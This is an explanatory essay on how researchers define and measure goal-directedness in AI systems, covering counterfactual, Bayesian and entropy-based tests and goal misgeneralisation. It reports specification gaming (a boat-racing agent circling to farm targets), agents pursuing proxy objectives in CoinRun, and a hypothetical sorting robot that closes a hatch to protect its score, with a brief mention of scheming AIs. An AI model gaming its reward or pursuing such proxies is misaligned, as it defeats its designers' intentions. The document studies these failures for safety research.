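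Ngo and colleagues give a looser definition, based on predicting which behaviour leads to favoured outcomes. It requires no separate search program or reward model, so a single network could meet it by representing outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and internal signals. The paper cites evidence that training can produce the necessary components. In a simple car-racing game, agents trained only on reward also learned to predict the results of their actions. The chess program AlphaZero learned concepts such as king safety, which programmers had written by hand into another chess program's scoring formula.

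None of these ingredients is a goal by itself. A chess commentator can recognise that a king is unsafe without trying to protect it, and a network might represent the king's safety without choosing moves to improve it. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks plan towards goals, and answering that would require experiments on the networks' internals.

Dennett doubts that a goal needs an internal counterpart. *Real Patterns* compares rules of thought to the principles of aerodynamics, which bird wings obey although nothing in the bird spells them out. He also argues that an internal state represents something only because of its role in regulating behaviour. If he is right, researchers cannot identify a goal inside a network without considering what the network does. But Hubinger and colleagues could accept this and still insist that two systems that have behaved identically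 so far may work differently inside, and that the difference will matter when the situation changes.

### Goals that respond to changed effects

Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One reads the rules, works through the possible continuations and picks the best move. The other looks up its moves in a table. If we reverse the rules, so that getting three in a row loses, the first program will still play perfectly, but the second will play just as before and lose to almost anyone. Shah suggests that a system has a goal if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

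*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formalises a similar idea by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had other effects on the world. The definition rests on the premise that an agent acts as it does because of the outcome it expects. A firm, for instance, sets a price because it expects to make a profit, and it would act differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

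They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle square of a row of three. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q and on the left otherwise. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, that comes to 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, so going right is better than going left, which succeeds with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap and the mouse should go left. The same happens if they leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that p is 0.25. In each case the mouse needs enough trials to learn about the change. If it adapts, its choice of direction counts as a decision.

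The method also distinguishes goals from means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese. If the researchers broke that connection, so that the mouse had the same chance of cheese wherever it ended up, it would stop responding to those changes. Reaching a particular square is therefore a means to the goal of getting the cheese. But this result depends on which variables the researchers include in their model. If they left out the cheese, the method would identify the mouse's position as the goal.

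This approach can reveal influence that designers did not intend. Some researchers had proposed to make recommendation systems safer by training them on clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of on real clicks. They hoped the system would then have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from data on how people behaved after seeing earlier recommendations. If people's opinions shifted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the system's recommendations. Because the system would be adapting to its influence on people's opinions, Kenton and colleagues would call that influence goal-directed.

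Kenton and colleagues conclude from this definition that the training process is an agent, but the trained policy generally is not. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, whereas a policy with fixed weights generally does not adapt to changes in what its actions do. They see this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

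That answer is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a finished network will do, because the training process, which may have been able to adapt, is no longer running. But a system can adapt without any change to its weights or code. The noughts-and-crosses program that reads the rules, for example, uses the same code before and after they change. A trained network might do something similar if it received information about the new situation as input, and researchers can test whether it does.

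### A thermostat and a wasp

Dennett is willing to say that a thermostat has a few beliefs and desires, though he calls it as degenerate a case as one could consider. It turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. But the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so not much about the mechanism makes its "beliefs" about heat. Dennett then imagines a thermostat that can also see shivering people, buy its own fuel and infer that it is probably somewhere cold from learning that it is in Winnipeg in December. The more such abilities the device has, the harder it is to use for anything except keeping a room warm. He sees no definite point at which it acquires real beliefs.

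Bennett would say the simple thermostat has no goals, because one kind of input leads to one kind of output. On the representational account, its temperature setting might count as a goal, since it stands for an outcome and affects when the boiler comes on. But the thermostat does not search for plans or predict the results of its actions, so it meets neither Hubinger and colleagues' definition nor Ngo and colleagues' looser one.

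Kenton and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual account by supposing that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent only when we include the process of designing it.

A digger wasp called Sphex is the standard example of an animal that seems purposeful until someone interferes. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for its young, drags it to the entrance of a burrow, goes inside alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while the wasp is inside, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. Dean Wooldridge's "The Machinery of the Brain" (1963) popularised the story, in which one wasp repeated the routine forty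 times. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later used it to illustrate how behaviour that looks intelligent can be mechanical.

The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the original observations in 1879, also tried the experiment on another colony, where the wasps gave up the routine after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. The philosopher Fred Keijzer reviewed the later studies in "The Sphex Story" (2013) and found that the repetition varied, so the usual version of the story is misleading. The visit to the burrow may also have a practical use. Fabre described the wasp turning round inside and pulling the cricket in by its antennae, which works only if the cricket is lying at the entrance.

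For the wasp that repeated itself forty times, a fixed routine predicts the next move better than the goal of getting the cricket into the burrow. The goal is the better predictor for the wasps that changed their approach. These wasps also come closer to passing the counterfactual test, since they changed their behaviour when leaving the cricket outside stopped working. The wasp that repeated itself still fetched the cricket back each time, so it may have been flexible in getting the cricket to the entrance but not in what it did next. We can't tell from these observations whether anything in the wasp's brain represents a cricket in a burrow. That would require studying the brain.

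### A sorting robot built in three ways

The following thought experiment is an illustration and does not describe a real machine. A robot sorts small metal parts into labelled trays on a table. When it meets a part that it cannot classify, it throws the part away. An onlooker might say that it wants to rid the table of anything it does not understand. Whether that is a good description depends on how the robot works, and there are at least three possibilities:

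- **Default rule.** A programmer wrote an instruction to sweep a part into the waste bin whenever the classifier's confidence is below 60%.
- **Learned habit.** A network trained on reward, in a workshop where odd-looking parts were usually rubbish, learned to sweep them away. Its weights are now fixed.
- **Planner.** The robot predicts the result of each sequence of actions open to it and chooses the one with the best score. The score is the share of parts on the table that it has classified.

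In the ordinary workshop, all three robots sweep odd parts away. The table shows what each would do if someone glued an odd part in place, offered a label for it, or gave the robot access to a hatch that only odd parts come through.

| Design | Part glued down | Label offered | Hatch within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | Sweeps at it again and again | Sorts the part if the label raises the classifier's confidence; otherwise sweeps | Leaves it open |
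| Learned habit | Probably keeps sweeping, but may do something unexpected | Probably sweeps, unless training included labels | Leaves it open, unless training rewarded closing it |
| Planner | Tries something else, if it predicts that sweeping will fail | Uses the label or throws the part away | Closes it, if it plans far enough ahead |

When there are ten parts on the table and the planner has classified nine of them, its score, the share of parts classified, is 9/10. Using the label on the last part would raise the score to 10/10, and throwing the part away would raise it to 9/9. Both equal 1, so the planner will take whichever option is easier. Neither removing odd parts nor identifying them is a goal in itself for the planner. If its score were the number of classified parts, using the label would give 10 and throwing the part away would give 9, so it would always use the label.

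Whether the robot closes the hatch depends on how far ahead it plans. If it looks only one move ahead, it has no reason to close the hatch, because doing so does not improve the table on that move. Suppose instead that it adds up its scores over the next hundred moves, and that an odd part arrives every five moves and takes one move to remove. Each arrival lowers the score from 1 to 0.9 for one move, so about twenty arrivals lower the total by about 2 points. Closing the hatch avoids that loss. The same goal can therefore lead to a new and possibly unwelcome action when the robot's planning improves.

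On the interpretive account, "it wants a fully classified table" describes the planner well because it predicts all three responses. It describes the robot with the default rule less well than the rule itself does, because it wrongly predicts that the robot will close the hatch. To apply the counterfactual test, we could redirect the waste bin so that everything in it falls back onto the table. If we tell the planner about the change, it will stop sweeping. The other two robots will keep sweeping, although retraining the network in the altered workshop would probably produce a different habit. Only the planner has an internal objective that an engineer could identify.

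As with the agent in the corridor, a single test can mislead in either direction. If the planner wrongly predicts that one more sweep will loosen the glued part, it may sweep as persistently as the rule-based robot, even though it has a goal. A programmer could also add rules telling the rule-based robot to use a scraper on stuck parts and to close the hatch after three odd parts in an hour. The robot would then pass the tests it had failed, but it might still fail in a situation the programmer had not foreseen, such as a jammed hatch.

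As a programmer adds more instructions of this kind, at some point the goal becomes a shorter and more useful description than the full list. Dennett could then say that the robot has the goal, while Hubinger and colleagues would still say that it is not an optimiser. Joe Carlsmith's report "Scheming AIs" (2023) describes a similar contrast in trained networks. In a "clean" system, one part stores the goal and another works out how to achieve it. A "messy" system can also be goal-directed, Carlsmith argues, but its behaviour comes from a tangle of learned responses that does not divide up in this way. If an engineer finds no separate goal inside a capable network, that is evidence against a clean design, but the network may still get round obstacles to reach the same outcome. A messy network may also be harder to correct, because there is no single part to replace.

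The AI researcher Alex Turner warns in "Dreams of AI Alignment: The Danger of Suggestive Names" (2024) that names can make a system seem more purposeful than it is. "Reward", for example, sounds like something a trained network wants, but it is a number the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. Whether the network seeks reward is a separate question. Calling the sorting robot's default rule "keep_table_pure" could mislead us in the same way. A simple precaution is to rename the rule "rule_17" and see which predictions still follow. We would still expect the robot to sweep away parts when its confidence is below 60%, but we would have no reason to expect it to close the hatch. If we renamed the planner's scoring formula "formula_17", we would still expect the planner to close the hatch.

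## Testing a goal hypothesis against behaviour

An observer can treat "this system has a goal" as a hypothesis and check how well it predicts what the system does. A good fit is weak evidence of a goal unless the hypothesis is compared with a rival, because a simple habit may predict the behaviour just as well. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description, based on Dennett's contrast between the intentional and physical stances. It describes a device by a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by an objective and the assumption that the system acts more or less well to achieve it.

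A rule and an objective can both describe the same system, so the test is which predicts its behaviour better for its length. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone, but "it wants to reach the ground" does not. For a thermostat, the rule and the objective are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play at a high level without looking ahead. A full statement of its rule would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. Orseau and colleagues therefore think an agent description suits the network, even though it runs no search and so would not be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

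### The two mixtures

An observer seldom knows in advance which objective or which rule to test. Each side of the contest is therefore a mixture, meaning a weighted average of the predictions of many hypotheses. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the two mixtures as

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

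Here τ is the observed trajectory, the sequence of situations and moves. The first sum runs over reward functions R, each standing for a possible objective, and the second over devices d. The weights η (the priors) state how plausible each hypothesis was before anyone saw the behaviour, and on each side they add up to 1. If the observer also starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

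P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

The weights add up to 1, so neither side can win just by including a hypothesis for every possible outcome. Each hypothesis would then have a tiny weight, and the one that happened to fit would contribute little to the average.

### A detour worth a factor of 81

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a system in a corridor. Under the first, it is a device that steps right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. Under the second, it is an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end and, at each step, follows the shortest route with probability 0.9. If the corridor is clear and the system takes six steps right, the probability of this is 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and further walks down clear corridors will not change it.

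Now a wall blocks the corridor, and the way round it starts two steps to the left. The system takes two steps left and then four right. All six steps lie on the shortest route, so their probability under the agent hypothesis is still 0.531. Under the device hypothesis it is 0.1² × 0.9⁴ = 0.00656. The ratio is 81, a factor of 9 for each step left. With equal priors, the probability that the system is an agent rises to 98.8%.

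That figure depends on who was allowed to compete. Suppose someone adds a second device, which steps right unless it meets a wall and then goes round it, again with probability 0.9 a step. This device also gives the detour a probability of 0.531, so taken alone it erases the agent's advantage. In a mixture, the effect depends on its weight:

| Share of the device side's weight given to "go round walls" | Ratio in favour of the agent |
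|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| 1% | 45 |
| 50% | 2 |
| All | 1 |

The evidence for an agent can weaken similarly. If the observer had spread the weight equally over ten goals and only one of them, the right-hand end, fitted the detour, the original ratio would fall from 81 to about 8. The starting odds matter too. Someone who initially thought that only one system in a hundred was an agent would still put the probability at 45% after a ratio of 81.

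The observer can make the weights less subjective by basing them on length. Orseau and colleagues consider giving each device a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that every extra bit halves the weight. If the rule about walls takes ten extra bits, it gets about 1/1,024 of the device side's weight, and the agent's lead after one detour is about 75. But this penalty applies only once. Further walls of the same kind count against the simple device but not against the one with the extra rule, so the agent's lead can never exceed 1,024. To increase it further, the observer needs a different kind of obstacle, such as a locked door whose key lies to the left.

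Comparing hypotheses by length also raises a difficulty. In a general programming language, one can write a device that consists of a planner and a goal, so any agent can also be described as a device with a fixed amount of extra code. Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing this problem with a prior that also penalises long computations. But they don't penalise agents for the planning computation, so almost everything may then look like an agent. To correct this, they propose doubling the length penalty on goals. This is a reasonable correction, but it also shows that someone has to choose how to weigh the two kinds of hypothesis.

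### Trials on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where they moved a triangle along paths they chose. Their agent mixture contained four goals, one for each balloon. Their devices chose each move based on the previous move and the type of cell ahead, which together have 24 possible combinations.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device mixture gave the path a probability more than 200 million times higher than the agent mixture did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture gave the higher probability, by a factor of about 940. The agent mixture's probability was also higher when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest path had 36. The blue balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule, and this outweighed the detours.

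On another path, the system turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues remark that a turning rule explains this path without any purpose, though one might be tempted to say that the system "wants to avoid walls". The method classified the system as a device. This is weaker evidence against a wall-avoiding goal than it seems, because the four goals in the agent mixture did not include that one. The calculation showed only that a turning rule predicts the path better than seeking a balloon does.

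The choice of hypotheses reversed the result in another trial, in which the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues score each hypothesis by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the behaviour, so lower scores mean better predictions. The hypothesis that the triangle was a device scored 64.5, better than the 92.1 for an agent with a single lasting goal. The hypothesis of an agent that could occasionally switch goals scored 30.3, better than both.

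A hypothesis can also win the comparison without predicting the behaviour well, if the other hypothesis predicts it even worse. For 100 random moves, the method gave a 92% probability of a device, with scores of 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents (lower is better). Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either.

Langosco and colleagues later checked that the method could distinguish a system that competently goes to the wrong place from one that has stopped acting competently. They calculated both mixtures for four kinds of path on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals in the agent mixture were every accessible square and the intended goal, wherever it was. The scores are again negative logarithms.

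| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless the path crosses a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified the second path as an agent's, even though it ended in the wrong place, and the third as a device's. The differences on the three agent-like paths are large. The difference of 15.9 in the second row means that the agent mixture gave the path a probability about 8 million times higher, so even an observer who initially put the odds at a thousand to one against an agent would reach the same conclusion.

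However, a script produced all four kinds of path, not a trained network. Langosco and colleagues designed the second kind to match the behaviour of their trained maze agents. The check therefore shows that the formulas sort clear cases correctly, but not how well they would handle the messier behaviour of a real network. The devices were also at a disadvantage because they could respond only to their last move and the type of cell in front of them. The experiment did not include a device with a table of one move for each of the 400 squares, which could produce the first two kinds of path. The agents would probably have kept their lead even then, because such a table is a far longer description than "go to that square". Langosco and colleagues concede that useful priors over objectives are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

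### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A different approach is to choose one goal and ask how much it helps to predict behaviour, compared with guessing at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call their version maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy here is a measure of randomness. They start with a utility function U, which scores outcomes. For every average score that some policy could achieve, they find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies serve as models of a system that pursues U with some degree of competence, and they assume nothing else about it. MEG is the predictive accuracy of the best of these models, minus the accuracy of a uniform guess:

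MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ ( log π_me(D | observations) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_me ranges over the model policies, D is a decision, n is the number of options, and E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows π. The sum is over all the decisions the system makes.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model assigns probability 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese, so the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting at random, with probability 0.5 for each direction, gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would be perfectly predictable and would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69,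 the maximum for one choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret these numbers as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After ten trials, the evidence would on average favour the goal-directed policy by odds of about 7 to 1 for the first mouse and 1,024 to 1 for the second.

MEG compares the goal hypothesis with chance, whereas the earlier test compared it with a set of rules, so a habit can score well. A mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 for seeking cheese if the cheese is always on the right, the same as a perfect cheese-seeker. If the cheese is on the left half the time, the same mouse scores 0, because assuming that it seeks cheese, with any level of skill, predicts its choices no better than a coin flip does. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG applies to the distribution of situations in which it is measured. They suggest that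 testing a system under deliberate changes to its environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that merely correlate with them, but they leave this to future work.

A score of 0 can therefore mean that the system chooses at random, that its choices follow a pattern unrelated to the goal, or that it has no influence over the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system cannot be goal-directed, in their sense, towards something it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does can change whether it gets cheese, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility is the uniform one, so the only available model is a uniform guess, which scores 0 once the accuracy of a uniform guess is subtracted.

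A system can also score high while doing badly on the utility function. A mouse that always runs away from cheese scores 0.69, because its moves are as easy to predict from where the cheese is as those of a mouse that always runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such scores a negative sign.

If the goal is unknown, a program can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. They enlarged the region from one square along each edge to four, and calculated an optimal policy for each size. MEG for the programmed reward fell from 37.8 to between 16.8 and 21.4, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. But when the program searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed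 between 32 and 36. The policies took the agent to the nearest goal squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its moves better than the programmed reward did.

The result also depends on which variables the utility function may use. If the class of functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, just as a utility function written to fit a lectern made the lectern look purposeful. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring outcomes rather than actions, and they warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. But if the utility function omits a variable that the system strongly pursues, the system may get a misleadingly low score.

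### Separating willingness from capability

A system may also get a low score because it lacks skill, as a corridor agent would if it wanted to reach the far end but could not find the way round a wall. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

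GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

For example, suppose a model has to stack the two tallest of several blocks, whose heights range from 5 to 10 cm. A tower of two randomly picked blocks averages 15 cm. If the model measures well enough to average 18 cm but averages only 17, its GD is 2/3. A model that measures less accurately and could average at most 16 cm has a GD of 1 if it averages 16, even though its towers are shorter.

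To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately. In one part, it only had to estimate the height of a single block from noisy measurements, and it could take as many as it liked. They recorded its errors, then ran a simulation that added errors of the same size to the heights of the blocks in the full task and picked the two that seemed tallest. They used the true height of those two blocks as the result the model would get if it fully used its capabilities.

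The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their skills, especially when the task required gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and carried on without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a GD of 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which supports the idea that GD measures something more stable than luck with one prompt. The method is likely to stay of interest longer than the scores,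 because all these models are now old.

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks and understands how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked the second assumption using the models' written reasoning, and some tasks needed a hint. They measured only goals given in the prompt, so a model that training has pushed to finish quickly might score low because speed competes with precise measurement, rather than because its behaviour lacks direction. A high score also doesn't rule out a device that follows a fixed rule. A program with the rule "measure every block ten times and stack the two that seem tallest" would make full use of its modest ability and score about 1.

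*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also treats capability as a confounding factor, since an agent may fail consistently because it lacks skill. The researchers tested an agent's skills first and then altered its environment. Its behaviour was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult, but sensitive to irrelevant cues that looked like goals. The researchers also examined the agent's internal signals.

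### No cheese, a black hole and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Most of their objections to behavioural measures concern MEG, and some are easier to answer than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from the mouse's grid. All strategies are then equally good, so looking for cheese can't be distinguished from wandering at random. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it would make any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues' theorem gives this case a score of 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so it does not prove that the mouse lacks the goal. That is correct, but MacDermott and colleagues can accept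 it, because they treat MEG as a measure of evidence and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the theorem still applies, since the mouse's choices lead to different states on the way. The theorem as stated requires that the mouse can't influence anything the utility function depends on, but the proof works whenever all policies have the same expected utility. So if only ending up in the hole counts, MEG is 0. If getting there sooner counts for more, MEG can be above 0 for a mouse that takes the shortest route. The answer depends on the formalisation, as Rajcic and Søgaard say, but the two formalisations describe different goals, so they should give different answers.

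Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method could handle such cases by taking capability into account, but it would need an extra rule. When every policy has the same result, the mouse does no better by using its full capabilities than by choosing at random, so GD is undefined (0 divided by 0).

Their objection about granularity is more serious, because one can always add another condition to the description of a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something to eat, or to stop another mouse from having it. Experiments can separate particular pairs of goals, for instance by offering the mouse a different cheese, but there will always be pairs left to test. The formal methods compare only the goals that someone has already listed. MEG may even favour too narrow a goal, as it did in CliffWorld. MacDermott and colleagues also prove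 that when a system can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the final one. A mouse that goes to a square because cheese is there will therefore score at least as high for reaching the square as for getting the cheese. This makes it harder to tell which of several goals a system pursues than whether its behaviour is organised around outcomes at all.

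The last of these objections concerns systems that respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which chooses its move based on the other's. The causal diagram then contains a loop, which the models behind MEG do not allow. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but they require further assumptions, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the mice are trained networks with fixed weights, an observer can partly avoid the problem by treating the second mouse's fixed policy as part of the environment and measuring the first mouse as before. The result holds only for that opponent and would be out of date as soon as the second mouse learned something. Langosco and colleagues also admit that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into the division between agents and devices.

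Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that these measures show only how well a formal model fits the system, not an underlying property of it. They accept that the measures can be useful in practice if researchers state the assumptions. They go too far when they add that anyone who probes for intentional behaviour will find it. Orseau and colleagues looked for agents but classified the triangle running in circles as a device, and Langosco and colleagues classified the mostly random path the same way.

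### Dependence on a model

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system counts as an agent depends on earlier commitments, such as where to draw the line between the system and its surroundings and which causal variables to include. The paper calls these commitments arbitrary and refers to them together as a reference frame.

The examples above support the claim that results depend on modelling choices. Adding one rule about walls reduced a ratio from 81 to either 45 or 2, and allowing agents to switch goals reversed a verdict. MacDermott and colleagues also found that Kenton and colleagues' method detects an agent in one causal diagram of the mouse but not in another that describes essentially the same situation. MEG gives both diagrams the same score. Improving the method can therefore remove some kinds of dependence, although MEG still depends on the choice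 of variables.

An attribution can depend on the observer's choice of hypotheses and weights without being arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on the reference frame, but someone who measures it relative to the track cannot choose the result. Similarly, once the observer has set the hypotheses and weights, the behaviour determines the result, which may not be what the observer expected.

Suppose the agent hypothesis and the "go round walls" rule are equally well supported after the detour, and the experimenter now installs the locked door with its key two steps to the left. The agent hypothesis predicts that a system able to use keys will fetch the key, and the rule about walls does not. If the system goes left, the agent hypothesis becomes the better supported of the two. Someone could then add a rule about keys, but because that rule was written after the result, it would have to be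 tested on the next obstacle. If the system stays at the door, the agent hypothesis loses support, unless a separate test shows that the system cannot use keys.

Such tests will not settle every case. In ordinary use, describing a thermostat as a device or as an agent gives the same predictions, and the two descriptions are about equally long, so a small change in the priors can change which one is favoured. The choice of label is then close to arbitrary, but it doesn't affect what anyone expects the thermostat to do.

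## Proxy objectives and goal misgeneralisation

A system can behave as though it has an objective that its designers did not intend. The intended objective is what the designers trained the system to achieve, such as collecting a coin. A proxy objective is a different objective that correlates with the intended one in training but can diverge from it elsewhere, such as reaching the place where the coin always was in training. The behavioural objective is the one that the system appears to optimise, judging by its behaviour, and it need not exist as a state inside the system.

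Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a system stays competent on unfamiliar inputs but pursues a proxy objective. Researchers have defined it precisely in different ways, so the same behaviour sometimes counts as goal misgeneralisation under one definition but not another.

### Competing definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for agents trained on reward. A policy shows it if, in the new setting, the policy earns little reward and the agent mixture predicts its behaviour better, on average, than the device mixture does. An observer can then rank the possible objectives R by

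η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R),

so an objective gains weight the better it predicts the observed path τ. For their trained agents, Langosco and colleagues did not calculate the mixtures. They proposed a plausible objective and checked it against what the agents did.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers any learning system and needs no reward. They call a system capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or some brief extra training, would make it do the task well, compared with learning the task from nothing. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already performs the corresponding task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then requires three things of the system in the new setting:

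- It is capable of the intended task.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Neither definition requires an internally represented goal, and Shah and colleagues say so explicitly. But the two definitions sometimes classify the same behaviour differently. Suppose an agent runs skilfully to the end of a level, but its network has lost all information about what a coin looks like. Langosco and colleagues' definition can count this as goal misgeneralisation. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure if the agent would need as much training to collect coins as a new agent would. Conversely, a language model that asks an unnecessary question may satisfy Shah and colleagues' definition even though a one-line rule predicts the question well.

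Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, offer a more compact version. They write π^R for a policy that maximises the intended reward R. An agent with policy π misgeneralises if there is another reward R′ such that

π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R in training, and

π ≈ π^R′ but π^R′ ≉ π^R in the test.

The agent acts like a maximiser of R′ in both settings, but this looks like maximising R only in training. Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy, because whatever an agent does, some reward function rewards exactly that behaviour, just as even a lectern can be described as maximising some utility function. The other definitions each have a safeguard. Langosco and colleagues spread limited prior weight over the possible objectives, and Shah and colleagues ask that their examples involve a non-trivial task on which the system scores nearly as well as possible.

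### Wrong rewards and lost skills

Designers can also get behaviour they did not want because they rewarded the wrong thing. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a case in which OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored more by going round in circles, crashing and catching fire, than it could by finishing the race. Researchers call this specification gaming. Unlike the boat-racing agent, an agent that misgeneralises scores badly on the reward its designers wrote.

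A capability failure differs in another way, which one of Shah and colleagues' examples illustrates with a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. The researchers then tried two changes:

| Case | Score on the written reward | Competent behaviour? | Kind of failure |
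|---|---|---|---|
| Boat that circles to hit targets | High | Yes | Misspecified reward |
| Sphere agent with a partner that takes a wrong order | Below that of random moves | Yes, it follows the partner past obstacles | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Sphere agent with its view turned upside down | Low | No, it gets stuck | Capability failure |

In the second case the agent lost points repeatedly and carried on following, although it received its past rewards as part of its input.

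To tell whether a system was given the wrong reward or learned the wrong goal, we need to know what its training rewarded, and this is not always recorded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training included few harmful questions, it may have learned to give informative answers and carried this over to harmful questions. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred answers like the one about shoplifting, in which case the model did what it was rewarded for. Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

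### The coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

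The agents still picked up many coins, because a coin is often on their path. To test whether they did so by accident, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents and made the coin invisible. These agents earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, which is good evidence that they ignored it. The original agents may not have ignored the coin entirely, since they missed it somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for a policy that could not see it.

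Armstrong and colleagues compared a trained agent with a script that took no input from the screen and switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. Over 50,000 levels, the agent got the coin 59.13% of the time and the script 55.50%. A gap this size over so many levels is unlikely to be chance, but the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The researchers also saw the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

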